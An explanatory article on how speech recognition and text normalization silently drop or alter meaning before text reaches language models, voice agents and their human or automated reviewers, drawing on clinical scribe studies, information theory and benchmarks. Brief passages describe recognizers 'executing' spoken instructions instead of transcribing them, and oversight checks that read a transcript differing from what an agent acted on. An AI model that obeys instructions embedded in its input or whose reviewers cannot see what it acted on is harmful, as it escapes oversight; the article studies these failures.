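# Silent information loss before text reaches AI systems and their reviewers

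## What happens to speech and text before a model or a reviewer sees them?

Many AI systems that take spoken input work from a transcript produced by automatic speech recognition (ASR) software. Other software tidies the transcript before it reaches a language model, a program that learned to write text from large amounts of it. Written documents go through similar steps when software extracts the words from a scan or a web page and strips out stray characters. A pipeline is the sequence of these steps, or stages, from the original speech or document to the final output. Upstream means earlier in the pipeline, and downstream means later.

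Every processing stage discards something, usually on purpose, such as background noise when a medical visit is transcribed. Silent information loss occurs when a stage drops or changes a word that the meaning depends on but still produces tidy, grammatical text, so the people who check the text have no reason to look again.

### One sentence on its way to the record

Ambient scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists what these products can do: record the conversation, transcribe it, summarise the transcript and then, depending on the product, attach clinical codes, write referral letters and fill in the patient's record.

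Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, built such a pipeline and ran 272 simulated consultations through it, first with clean audio and then with several levels of background noise. In one consultation, the patient says that a sore spot looks a little red and tender, "but I don't see that larger circular rash". A spreading circular rash is a classic early sign of Lyme disease, so the denial is worth recording.

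The microphone picks up only sound, so if the patient points at a leg or the doctor bends down to look, the recording doesn't capture it unless somebody describes it aloud. Software may then process the audio before speech recognition starts. NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether a product reduces background noise, filters out unwanted frequencies, or removes interruptions and long silences.

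The audio then goes to the recognizer. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper, which processes thirty seconds of audio at a time and takes a measurement every ten milliseconds. An average word in conversation covers about 25 of those measurements, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The recognizer outputs a string of words, without the speaker's pitch, stress or emotion. When there was background noise, it also dropped the word "don't", so the transcript recorded the patient as seeing the rash.

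Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a way to express what a transcript leaves behind. Let A be the audio, T the transcript, and Y whatever the downstream task needs to find out. The mutual information I(A; Y) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. Billa's "acoustic surplus" is the difference

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

The surplus is close to zero for sorting news stories by topic, since the words are enough, but larger for detecting sarcasm. A bad transcript can create a surplus on any task, even one as simple as finding out whether a patient has a rash. The surplus cannot be negative, because the recognizer computes T from A alone. A later stage may guess missing information well from context or look it up in the patient's history, but no stage can recover that information from T.

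The transcript then goes through text normalization, which puts it into a standard form. Microsoft's *How to prepare display text format training data for custom speech* says that the company's speech service first recognizes speech as plain "lexical" text, then formats it as display text. Part of the formatting is inverse text normalization, which converts spoken forms into written ones. Microsoft's *Display text formatting with speech to text* gives the example of "six point five" becoming "6.5". Some products also delete hesitations. An option from the speech recognition company Speechmatics turns "Um, what would you like, hmm?" into "What would you like?" The rash sentence needs little more than a capital letter, a comma and a full stop, and this stage punctuates the false version the same way as the true one because it receives only the words, without the sound.

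A language model writes the note. If it works only from the ASR transcript, the system is called a cascade. The model must discard most of the conversation and keep what matters clinically. In the noisy run, the structured note recorded a symptom that the patient had explicitly denied. Jiang and colleagues had instructed their model to support safety-critical statements with word-for-word quotations from the transcript. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't prevent this error, because the quoted words do appear in the transcript.

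The last step is the clinician's review, which NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires for every note. The guidance also allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. (HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) dates this advice to March 2026.) There are decent privacy reasons for deletion, but it means the next doctor, the coding clerk and any software that reads the record receive only the summary.

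### How a recognizer chooses its words

Several strings of words usually fit a stretch of audio about equally well, and a recognizer has to choose among them. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the classical rule:

best W = the W that maximizes P(W) × P(X | W)

Here X is the audio and W is a candidate string of words. P(X | W) measures how well the sound fits the words, and P(W) measures how common such a string is in the language. The slides' example is the pair "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice peach", which sound much alike; P(W) favours the first. Whisper and systems like it fold both factors into one network. Jurafsky and Martin describe the part that writes the text as a language model conditioned on the audio. It produces one token (a word, or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the audio and on the tokens already written:

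P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

When noise masks a word, a speech recognizer relies less on the audio and more on which words usually occur together. It is then likely to output an ordinary phrase, whether or not anyone said it, which is why so many recognition errors read as fluent text. If "I don't see that" is transcribed as "I see that", the result is still good English. Whisper's developers saw an odd case of this during early development, described in a passage that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce. The models tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many of the training transcripts included speakers' names.

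Speech recognizers tend to produce fluent falsehoods when the link between text and sound is cut, but not always. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last processing block of the audio encoder in two recognizers, which wrecked the transcript of nearly every utterance. The results were garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. Recognizers built on large language models have failures of their own. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) identifies unintended translation, repetition with no basis in the audio, the deletion of large amounts of speech, and "instruction execution", where the system carries out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

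### Counting the errors

Evaluators count errors by aligning the recognizer's output with a reference transcript, which people have checked against the audio and evaluators treat as correct. Each difference is one of three kinds.

A substitution replaces one word with another. In the noisy recordings of Jiang and colleagues, a patient's "two hours" of intense pain became "two days". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 32 clinical studies, lists "none" transcribed as "one" among the typical mistakes in radiology. A deletion leaves a word out, as with the missing "don't". An insertion adds words that the speaker did not say. In the noisy version of one transcript, a patient with an aching ankle says "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug), which the patient never said.

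The word error rate (WER) adds up the three and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Jurafsky and Martin work through a line from a telephone call in which a speaker has left the portable phone upstairs. The recognizer made six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions against a reference of thirteen words, so the WER is 100 × 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, the figure can exceed 100%.

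The transcript dropped one word, "don't", from the patient's fifteen-word sentence about the rash, which gives a word error rate (WER) of 6.7%. The formula gives "don't" the same weight as any other word. The textbook's rough figures for good systems in 2023–24 are 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers and 11% on calls between family members, so 6.7% would be a respectable score on ordinary conversation.

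### When a loss is silent

A loss counts as silent when three things are true of it together.

- The meaning has changed, or part of it has gone. Deleting an "um" that carried no information does not qualify.
- The text still looks normal. It is well formed, and it contains no gap, warning or marker at the place where the change occurred.
- Later stages cannot see the source, so they have nothing to compare the text with.

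When a typist cannot make out a word and writes "[inaudible]", the information is lost, but everyone who reads the text later knows where the gap is, and somebody can replay the tape or ask the patient. Gibberish is also easy to notice. The telephone transcript in Jurafsky and Martin's example contains "I love to portable form of stores last night", and no reader will act on that. *Beyond WER: Entity and Disfluency Recall in Accented Conversational ASR* (2026) puts acoustic gibberish in a separate category from phonetic substitutions, such as "tea break" turning into "the break". Substitutions are more dangerous for a reader who has only the text, because they can pass for what the speaker said.

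Only some readers can check a note against what was said. The doctor who was in the room may remember that the patient denied having a rash, and a hospital that keeps its audio can check the recording. If the doctor signs the note without noticing the error and the recording is then deleted, which NHS England's advice permits, an error that the doctor could have caught for an hour or two becomes silent for everyone who opens the record later.

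### Who receives the text

Some recipients of the text are agents, which act on it, and others check it. The language model inside a scribe is a limited agent, but scribe products are expanding beyond notes. Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* that Abridge, a scribe company, has extended its product to insurance claims and nursing work. Voice agents, which carry out tasks for people who speak to them, also act on text. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a "chained" pipeline in which one component turns speech into text, an agent works on the text and calls whatever internal systems it needs, and a third component speaks the reply.

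The other kind of recipient is an overseer, a person or program that checks an AI system's inputs, actions or outputs. Examples include the clinician who approves a scribe's draft and the automated policy check that OpenAI suggests developers might run on the stored transcript before a chained agent responds. In the second case, the agent and the check depend on the same transcript, so if the recognizer has dropped a "don't", the check approves or blocks a request that the caller never made.

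An agent and its reviewer can also receive different versions of the same speech. OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice applications, uses models that take in audio directly. A separate speech recognition model produces the transcript of the user's speech, and OpenAI's reference pages warn that this transcript may differ from the voice model's interpretation. A reviewer who has only the transcript to explain why an agent misbehaved may be reading a sentence that had no effect on what the agent did.

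Evidence is mixed on whether models that accept audio solve this problem for agents. Billa compared several of them with cascades that used the same underlying language model. One, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade: when both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Others diverged more but performed no better. On emotion recognition, where direct access to the voice should help, all three openly available models scored below the cascades. The models tested were fairly small or older (the most capable was Gemini 2.0 Flash), and current ones may well do better. Audio models can also introduce their own errors. In one test in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a user asked for rap music. The cascade had a correct transcript and got the request right, while the audio model identified a request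 for music but recorded "rock" instead of "rap".

### Why the numbers come from medicine

Most measurements of this kind of loss are clinical. Doctors have dictated notes to software for many years, and the review by Atiku and colleagues covers studies published from 2008 to 2025 in radiology, emergency departments, general practice and psychiatry, among other settings. Medical records are also convenient to test because they consist largely of statements that are either right or wrong, such as a dose or the presence of a fever, and a physician can judge whether a mistake could hurt someone. Simulated consultations help too, because researchers can share the recordings without exposing real patients, and the important symptoms are written into the script beforehand.

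Booking agents and reviewers of AI transcripts rely on the same sort of pipeline, and the mechanism isn't specific to hospitals, so these systems should lose meaning in the same ways. The clinical figures are only a loose guide to how often this happens, because the vocabulary, the noise and the consequences of a wrong word all differ.

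## Why can a test of the model alone not find the loss?

Developers usually test a language model with model-level evaluation, in which they give it some text, treat that text as correct, and check whether the output follows from it. If a speech recognizer drops the "don't" from "I don't have a rash", a model that reports a rash passes because its output follows from the transcript. Pipeline-level evaluation compares the final output with the original source, so it counts the same report as an error.

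A better model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one patient reports seeing a circular rash and another reports not seeing one, but the speech recognizer drops the second patient's negation, so the model receives the same input for both. It has no basis for giving different answers, and the same answer would be wrong for one of the patients.

### The argument in bits

Information theory makes this precise. Let X be the fact in the source (whether the patient affirmed or denied the symptom), Z the text that the model receives, and Y the model's output. These letters differ from Billa's, where Y stood for the fact. The entropy of X measures how uncertain the fact is before anyone has read anything:

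H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty left after reading the text, and it is zero if the text always settles the question. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

When the model sees only Z, the three variables form a Markov chain, written X → Z → Y. This means that once the text is fixed, the output has no further connection to the source. A model that picks its words partly at random still fits the definition, provided that the randomness has nothing to do with the patient. The data-processing inequality holds for every such chain:

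I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

The output therefore carries no more information about the source than the text did. Xie writes in *Lecture 4* of an information theory course at Duke University, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The proof is short. The chain rule splits the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

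The term I(X; Y | Z) is the information the output adds about the source for someone who already has the text. This term is zero in a Markov chain, so setting the two right-hand sides equal gives I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Z).

Evaluators mostly report accuracy rather than bits, but a matching result exists for accuracy. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, the best possible classifier never makes fewer errors on a processed input than on the original. Both results limit anyone who has only the text, including a reviewer who checks the model's output against the transcript.

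### A thousand utterances

In a hypothetical example, a thousand patients each say one sentence about a symptom, and half of them deny having it. The recognizer drops the negation from ten of the denials and makes no other mistakes.

| | Transcript affirms | Transcript denies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient affirms | 500 | 0 |
| Patient denies | 10 | 490 |

A model that reads text perfectly scores 100% on the reference transcripts. It scores 99% (990 of 1,000) on the recognizer's transcripts when a tester compares its answers with what the patients said.

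A reader who sees only single sentences cannot answer more than 99% correctly. Of the 510 affirming transcripts, 500 are true and 10 are false, but they look alike. Answering "denied" to some of them at random loses about fifty correct answers for each one gained.

The loss in bits comes from the same table. Before reading, H(X) is one bit. A denying transcript leaves no doubt. An affirming transcript is false with probability 10/510, or about 2%, which leaves 0.139 bits of uncertainty, and 51% of the transcripts are of this kind:

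H(X | Z) = 0.51 × 0.139 + 0.49 × 0 ≈ 0.071 bits

So the text carries about 0.929 bits of the original 1 bit. Fano's inequality, which Xie's lecture also covers, gives a minimum error rate for the remaining uncertainty, H(X | Z). For a yes-or-no fact, the entropy of the error rate must be at least H(X | Z), so the error rate here must be at least 0.85%. The true minimum is 1%, so the bound is fairly tight.

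The average also does not show where the errors fall. Each error adds a symptom that a patient denied, so the error rate is 2% among patients who said no and zero among those who said yes. If the recognizer dropped a hundred negations instead of ten, accuracy against the source would fall to 90%, but the score on reference transcripts would stay at 100%.

### Benchmarks made of clean text

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically evaluate computer-use agents, which operate a computer on someone's behalf, with clean written instructions. These instructions are like the reference transcripts in the example. To test what happens when instructions arrive by voice, the researchers had one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.6-Luna, attempt the same 60 command-line tasks three times under each condition.

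The agent averaged 40.8% with the original written instructions and 36.4% with a version reworded the way a person would say it aloud. A synthetic voice then read out the reworded version. The agent scored 24.2% when a recognizer called Parakeet transcribed the audio and 40.8% when Gemini did. A company that tested only on written instructions would have reported the same figure for a voice product using either recognizer, although the one using Parakeet did far worse.

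The drop with Parakeet is several times larger than the variation between rounds, which was about three points. But the drop doesn't measure only lost meaning, because the agent also fails for other reasons, such as bad planning or a fault in the test environment.

Spoken question answering has produced similar gaps. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark in the Indian language Telugu, compares answers given to correctly written questions with answers given to speech recognition transcripts of the same questions. The transcripts made 11.9% of the answers worse and 4.8% better. In one case the recognizer replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar. The model correctly answered "fungus" when given the true question, but "heat" when given the transcript. In Korean, Jung and Choi's *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (2026) found a gap of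 under one point on clean audio and nearly thirty points in the heaviest noise. In both languages the researchers could measure the loss only because they had the true question to compare with.

Medical studies often focus on the model too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) reports that developers can customise a scribe's language model to produce a single document from a ward round involving several professions. It leaves to further research how accurate the speech recognition is and how that accuracy relates to errors in the notes.

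### Transcripts as the answer key

A test can use real recognizer output and still miss the loss if the evaluator also uses that output as the answer key. In the constructed example, a model graded against the ASR transcripts scores 100% again. A model that worked out the ten real denials, perhaps from the patients' earlier records, would score 99%, because its ten corrections would count as mistakes.

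*AegisVox* (2026), a study of how to protect privacy in long medical recordings without losing clinical content, relies partly on a key of this kind. GPT-5.4 extracted 25,778 checkable facts from ASR transcripts, and a judge then looked for each fact in transcripts of the processed audio. As a control, the researchers transcribed all 390 original recordings again and checked the new transcripts against the same list. They state that this control is not a human transcript and does not measure facts missing from the first extraction. That is enough to compare processed audio with unprocessed audio, which is the study's purpose. But if the first transcript and the later one contain the same mistake, the judge counts a false fact as preserved.

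Grading clinical notes against transcripts is reasonable because the obvious alternative, grading them against reference notes, is worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether facts established in the transcript survive into the clinical note. The paper also reports an audit of 98 reference notes from two public collections of consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its own transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, though not all of these are errors, since a short note may properly leave out some facts. The transcript is therefore the better standard for checking whether the note-writing stage drops information, but it cannot be used to check the stage that produced the transcript itself.

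*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents on customer service and workplace tasks, includes both kinds of evaluation. Its "faithfulness" score measures whether an agent stuck to its instructions, its tools' results and what the user asked for. For a cascade, this score is based on the transcript that the language model read, which is reasonable because the model never had the audio. If the recognizer gets one character of a booking code wrong and the agent faithfully uses the wrong code, the transcription error does not lower this score. A separate measure, task completion, compares the final state of the database with the state the scenario should have produced, so a change to the wrong booking counts as a failure.

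The benchmark judges the faithfulness of models that take in audio directly against what the user meant to say, without that allowance. A buyer who compares a cascade with an audio model on faithfulness alone is therefore comparing scores based on different standards. Bogavelli and colleagues separately check whether a cascade transcribed names, dates and codes correctly, but this diagnostic does not count toward the headline scores.

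Testing each component well does not fully test the pipeline, either. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a caller whose name an agent mishears, so that authentication fails. The outcome then depends on whether the agent asks for a spelling, hears the letters correctly, and combines them with what it already has. Separate tests of listening and tool use would miss failures that arise from that sequence. Pipeline scores, however, may barely change even when the text changes a lot. On 50 of the tasks in *Talk2Agent*, software that repaired technical terms in Parakeet's transcripts raised a measure of how much task value survived transcription from 7.7% to 23.2%, but the agent's actual score went from 22.6% to 22.7%.

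### Where the argument stops

The inequality applies only if the model has nothing but Z. A scribe's language model usually receives the whole consultation, and it may also have the patient's records. Call this extra material W. The chain is now X → (Z, W) → Y, and the limit becomes I(X; Z, W), which is at least I(X; Z). Suppose that in six of the ten damaged consultations the doctor later says "so, no rash". A model that reads everything could reach 99.6% if it relies on the later sentence rather than the earlier one. An agent on a live call can also ask the caller to repeat something, which amounts to a second reading of the source.

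Prior knowledge is also an input, but it only offers a better guess. If instead only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the symptom and the recognizer drops the negation from 20 of the 990 denials, then 30 transcripts affirm the symptom and 20 of them are false. A model that takes the text literally is right 98% of the time. A model that relies on the symptom's rarity and answers "denied" for every transcript is right 99% of the time, but it misses every patient who has the symptom. Prior knowledge can therefore raise accuracy even though the model still cannot tell the 10 real cases from the 20 false ones.

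The inequality also doesn't distinguish between information that matters and information that doesn't. *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* (2026) describes software that rates how effective a meeting was. Its speech recognizer had a word error rate of 32%, yet its ratings tracked human ratings about as well as ratings made from correct transcripts did. Billa found much the same for sorting news stories by topic, which takes only a few telling words. Accuracy stayed at 85.0% when a small version of Whisper replaced a large one. Transcription errors do more harm when the task is judging whether a film review is favourable, because one lost negation can reverse the answer. Two thirds of the reviews that both a cascade and a matching audio model misjudged had a degraded transcript.

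Processing text or audio is not always harmful. The inequality limits an ideal reader, and real models are not ideal. Turgeman and Tirer studied a simple classifier that estimates the average of each class from its training examples and assigns each new case to the nearer average. Those estimates are noisy when the number of examples is finite. Compressing the data into fewer dimensions, while keeping the classes as far apart as before, reduced the errors.

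*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that in theory contains all of an opponent's plans. A reader with limited computing power can use them only after someone has decrypted the message. The paper defines a measure of usable information, which processing can increase, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops another measure for observers with limited computation. An increase in usable information may explain why the agent in *Talk2Agent* scored higher on Gemini's transcripts than on the spoken-style text that the synthetic voice had read out, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

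The 510 affirming transcripts are alike, so no amount of computing will separate the ten false ones from the rest. Decryption, by contrast, works because different plans produce different encrypted messages.

A developer might try to rescue the model-level test by damaging the text on purpose, for instance by deleting "not" from a few hundred transcripts and counting how often the model is misled. This is a useful experiment, but it measures only one part of the total:

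P(wrong) = P(damaged) × P(wrong | damaged) + P(intact) × P(wrong | intact)

Testing the model on the deliberately damaged text measures P(wrong | damaged), and a clean benchmark measures P(wrong | intact). Neither measures P(damaged), the share of texts that arrive already altered. In the first constructed example, that share is 1%. If it were 0.01%, both test scores would be the same, but the pipeline would make a hundredth as many errors.

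The noisy consultations in *Beyond WER* come closer to real use because the recognizer made its own mistakes in them. The negation error rate rose from 19% with clean audio to 51% in the worst condition with competing speech. But the researchers chose those noise levels, so an estimate for a particular clinic would also need to account for how often its rooms are that loud.

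## How often do transcription errors change the meaning of a clinical record?

To count transcription errors, someone has to compare the text with the original audio. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for dictated medical notes. Before correction, roughly a third to two thirds of these notes contain at least one error that could mislead a later reader, and good editing removes most of the errors. Researchers know much less about errors in transcribing conversations, which is what ambient scribes do.

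### Dictated notes

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues followed 217 notes from dictation to the signed record in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018). The notes were dictated in 2016 by 144 physicians at two American hospital groups. Speech recognition software wrote the first draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. Pharmacy or medical students made the reference transcripts by playing each recording repeatedly at different speeds. The team also consulted the patient's record, for instance when a drug order was partly inaudible.

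| | Recognizer's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly, for example through a billing mistake or a lawsuit. Two physicians judged the errors independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

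Many of the changes are tiny. One physician reported a blockage of the bile duct ("There is distal biliary obstruction observed"), and the recognizer inserted "no" before "distal". "Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" became "Adequate evaluation", which wrongly implied that the examination could rule out a tumour. A patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation "did agree" with it in the draft. A list of four allergies lost all but yellow dye.

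The transcriptionists' edits reduced the number of clinically significant errors in the notes by 91%, and the physicians' review then roughly halved the number left. One remaining error concerned oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The physician had dictated 5 mg every four hours "PRN", which means as needed. The recognizer left out "PRN" and nobody put it back, so according to the signed note, the patient was taking the drug around the clock. Another signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

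When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Physicians signed sixteen notes that still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some clinicians do not review their notes thoroughly, or at all. Delay probably made the problem worse. The median time to signature was about 23 hours, and one note went unsigned for 146 days, though other staff could read notes before they were signed.

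The study is out of date as a measure of recognizers, since all the drafts came from a single product of ten years ago. Its counts are also probably a little low. When two people separately annotated a sample of notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of the errors that only one of them found were minor. The researchers also did not give negation its own category, so the study includes examples of an added or lost "no" but does not report how often they occurred.

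The study's most encouraging result depends on a transcriptionist, and ambient scribes don't use one. According to Zhou's final report on the project, *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, both hospital groups have since moved mainly to dictation that physicians correct themselves. In a small test of this arrangement, ten physicians dictated notes about fictional patients. They corrected 37 of the recognizer's errors, including eight in medical terms. The 26 errors they left in the notes were all in non-medical words, such as pronouns, articles and negations.

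Typed notes also contain errors. The same ten physicians left 57 errors in the notes they typed and 30 in the ones they dictated, although that difference could be due to chance. An earlier study by members of the 2018 team found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, slightly more than in the signed dictations. But in an Australian emergency department, notes made with speech recognition had 4.3 times as many errors as notes made with a keyboard. So dictation can be about as accurate as typing, but only if somebody corrects it properly.

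### Dictation with current systems

Speech recognizers have changed a great deal since 2016. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on the same 100 recordings of one researcher reading published surgical case reports, which averaged about 330 words. Reviewers looked for errors that changed the meaning, were not obvious at first sight and could affect a patient's care, which is close to the definition of silent information loss.

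| System | Median WER | Clinically significant errors | Transcripts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1% | 42 | 30% |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 77 | 44% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 87 | 48% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 89 | 53% |
| Heidi | 5.4% | 89 | 54% |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 143 | 62% |
| Amazon's medical recognizer | 14.9% | 145 | 68% |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 177 | 68% |

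The best figure came from an experimental combination that the researchers built. The other seven systems range from 44% to 68%, and with only 100 recordings, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Heidi made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper but slightly more clinically significant ones. Dragon, which is trained for healthcare, did better on clinical terms than on general English but still had the most clinically significant errors of any system.

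The errors closely resemble those of 2016. Heidi changed "hypothyroidism" to "hyperthyroidism", the opposite disorder. Amazon's recognizer transcribed "nodal metastasis", a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, as "no metastases". Whisper changed 50 micrograms of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to 15 mg, 300 times as much. Laboratory results and other investigations accounted for about 30% of the clinically significant errors. The reviewers thought 53 of the 849 could have caused serious deterioration or death if somebody had acted on them, and 21 of those concerned a drug or its dose.

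GPT-5 received only the text of the transcript. It removed 51 of the 89 clinically significant errors and introduced four new ones, including one that replaced "malformation" with "malignant". It corrected "flucocytosine" to the antibiotic flucloxacillin, which the context pointed to because the drug was treating a staphylococcal infection, but it left "6%" where the speaker had said "60%". These results may overstate how well the method works, because the case reports are public and their wording may have been in GPT-5's training data.

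O'Kane and colleagues expect more errors in a busy clinic because their test conditions, with one person reading finished prose in a controlled setting, were close to ideal for a speech recognizer. They tested only transcription, whereas in *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited the finished notes of three commercial scribes.

### Answers that are not quite words

A patient can report an allergy with a sound like "mm-hm" instead of a word. Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *"Mm-hm," "Uh-uh"*, tested how speech recognizers handle such sounds. Two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the test read aloud transcripts of 36 real primary care visits in Michigan. The researchers recorded them in a sound studio and ran the recordings through Google's and Amazon's recognizers for clinical conversations.

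The word error rate on ordinary words was 11.8% for Google and 12.8% for Amazon. The paper's abstract calls these overall rates, but its results section shows that they exclude sounds such as "mm-hm", "um" and "uh-uh". The visits contained 3,284 of these sounds. Most were fillers or signs that somebody was listening, but 76 carried clinical information, about two per visit, and patients made 75 of these. Google got 94.7% of the 76 wrong and Amazon 98.7%.

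The researchers judged that all 72 of Google's errors and 67 of Amazon's 75 lost the meaning. They found no case where a yes had become a no. In one visit the doctor asks, "And your dad had lung cancer?", the patient says "Mm-hm", and the reply is missing from the transcript. This loss is easier to notice than an inserted "no", because a careful reader may see that the question has no answer. A language model writing the note has to leave out the family history or guess.

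The figure for Google may overstate its errors. Across all uses of "mm-hm", its most common replacement was "um-hum", which many readers would take for a yes. Amazon's result is harder to discount because it deleted about two thirds of the 76 sounds. Tran and colleagues consider their figures close to a best case because the speakers were clear and recorded in a studio, although people reading "mm-hm" from a page may not sound quite like patients. They ran the test in November 2021, so it provides a baseline for current recognizers but little evidence of how well those perform.

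Short replies are one of several weak points of speech recognition in the literature that Atiku and colleagues reviewed. They report that errors in negation, laterality (left or right) and drug names persist across clinical settings. Laterality mistakes are among the most common in radiology, and recognizers almost never got the name of the heart drug metoprolol succinate right. In psychiatry, speech recognition missed about one in five terms related to depression and did worse on talk of self-harm. The review supports the claim that these errors recur, but it gives no overall frequency for any of them.

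### Text where nobody spoke

Speech recognizers sometimes output whole sentences during silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises the best-known measurement, from a 2024 study. Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection built around people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio, and 38% of these fabrications were harmful, for example by adding violence or making up an association. Fabrications were more common for speakers who paused for longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia.

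Zolkepli's own tests, from September 2026, used audio without speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 26 of 42 clips (61.9%) of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. If a lone full stop counts as output, it wrote something on every clip. Other researchers got quite different figures for the same model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% from a 2025 study, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Much of the difference probably comes from which sounds each group used and what it counted as an invention.

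Recognizers other than Whisper also write text when there is no speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR did so on 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. Models that answer questions about audio vary in whether they make this error. For two silent segments shown in *MECAT* (2025), a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found no speech in either.

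None of these percentages is a rate for medical visits, which are mostly talk. Zolkepli also ran the models without the speech detectors that many developers put in front of them. His search of ordinary recordings is a better guide. He looked for two signs of invented text: words transcribed where a detector found no speech, and one token repeated six or more times. He found these signs in 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, but in 0.01% of clips of carefully selected read speech. In the surgical dictations, O'Kane and colleagues found invented text in five of Whisper's 100 transcripts and one of Heidi's. Some of it was easy to spot, such as "Thank you for watching!", but some was plausible enough to alter the clinical meaning.

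Zolkepli cut the share of room-tone clips for which Whisper wrote words from 61.9% to 2.4% by retraining it on clips without speech and on synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The spoken phrases matter because a recognizer retrained only on clips without speech starts to drop real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained on non-speech audio but not on such phrases wrote words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered only 41% of phrases that someone had actually spoken, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. A recognizer that drops speech this way might well miss a patient's "mm-hm", although Zolkepli did not test medical visits.

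### What patients and doctors notice

Reports from everyday use mostly concern errors that someone happened to catch. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, looked into AI scribes after patients complained of mistakes in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. Several of those who wrote in had found errors that the professional had missed. One, who works in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Another respondent found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

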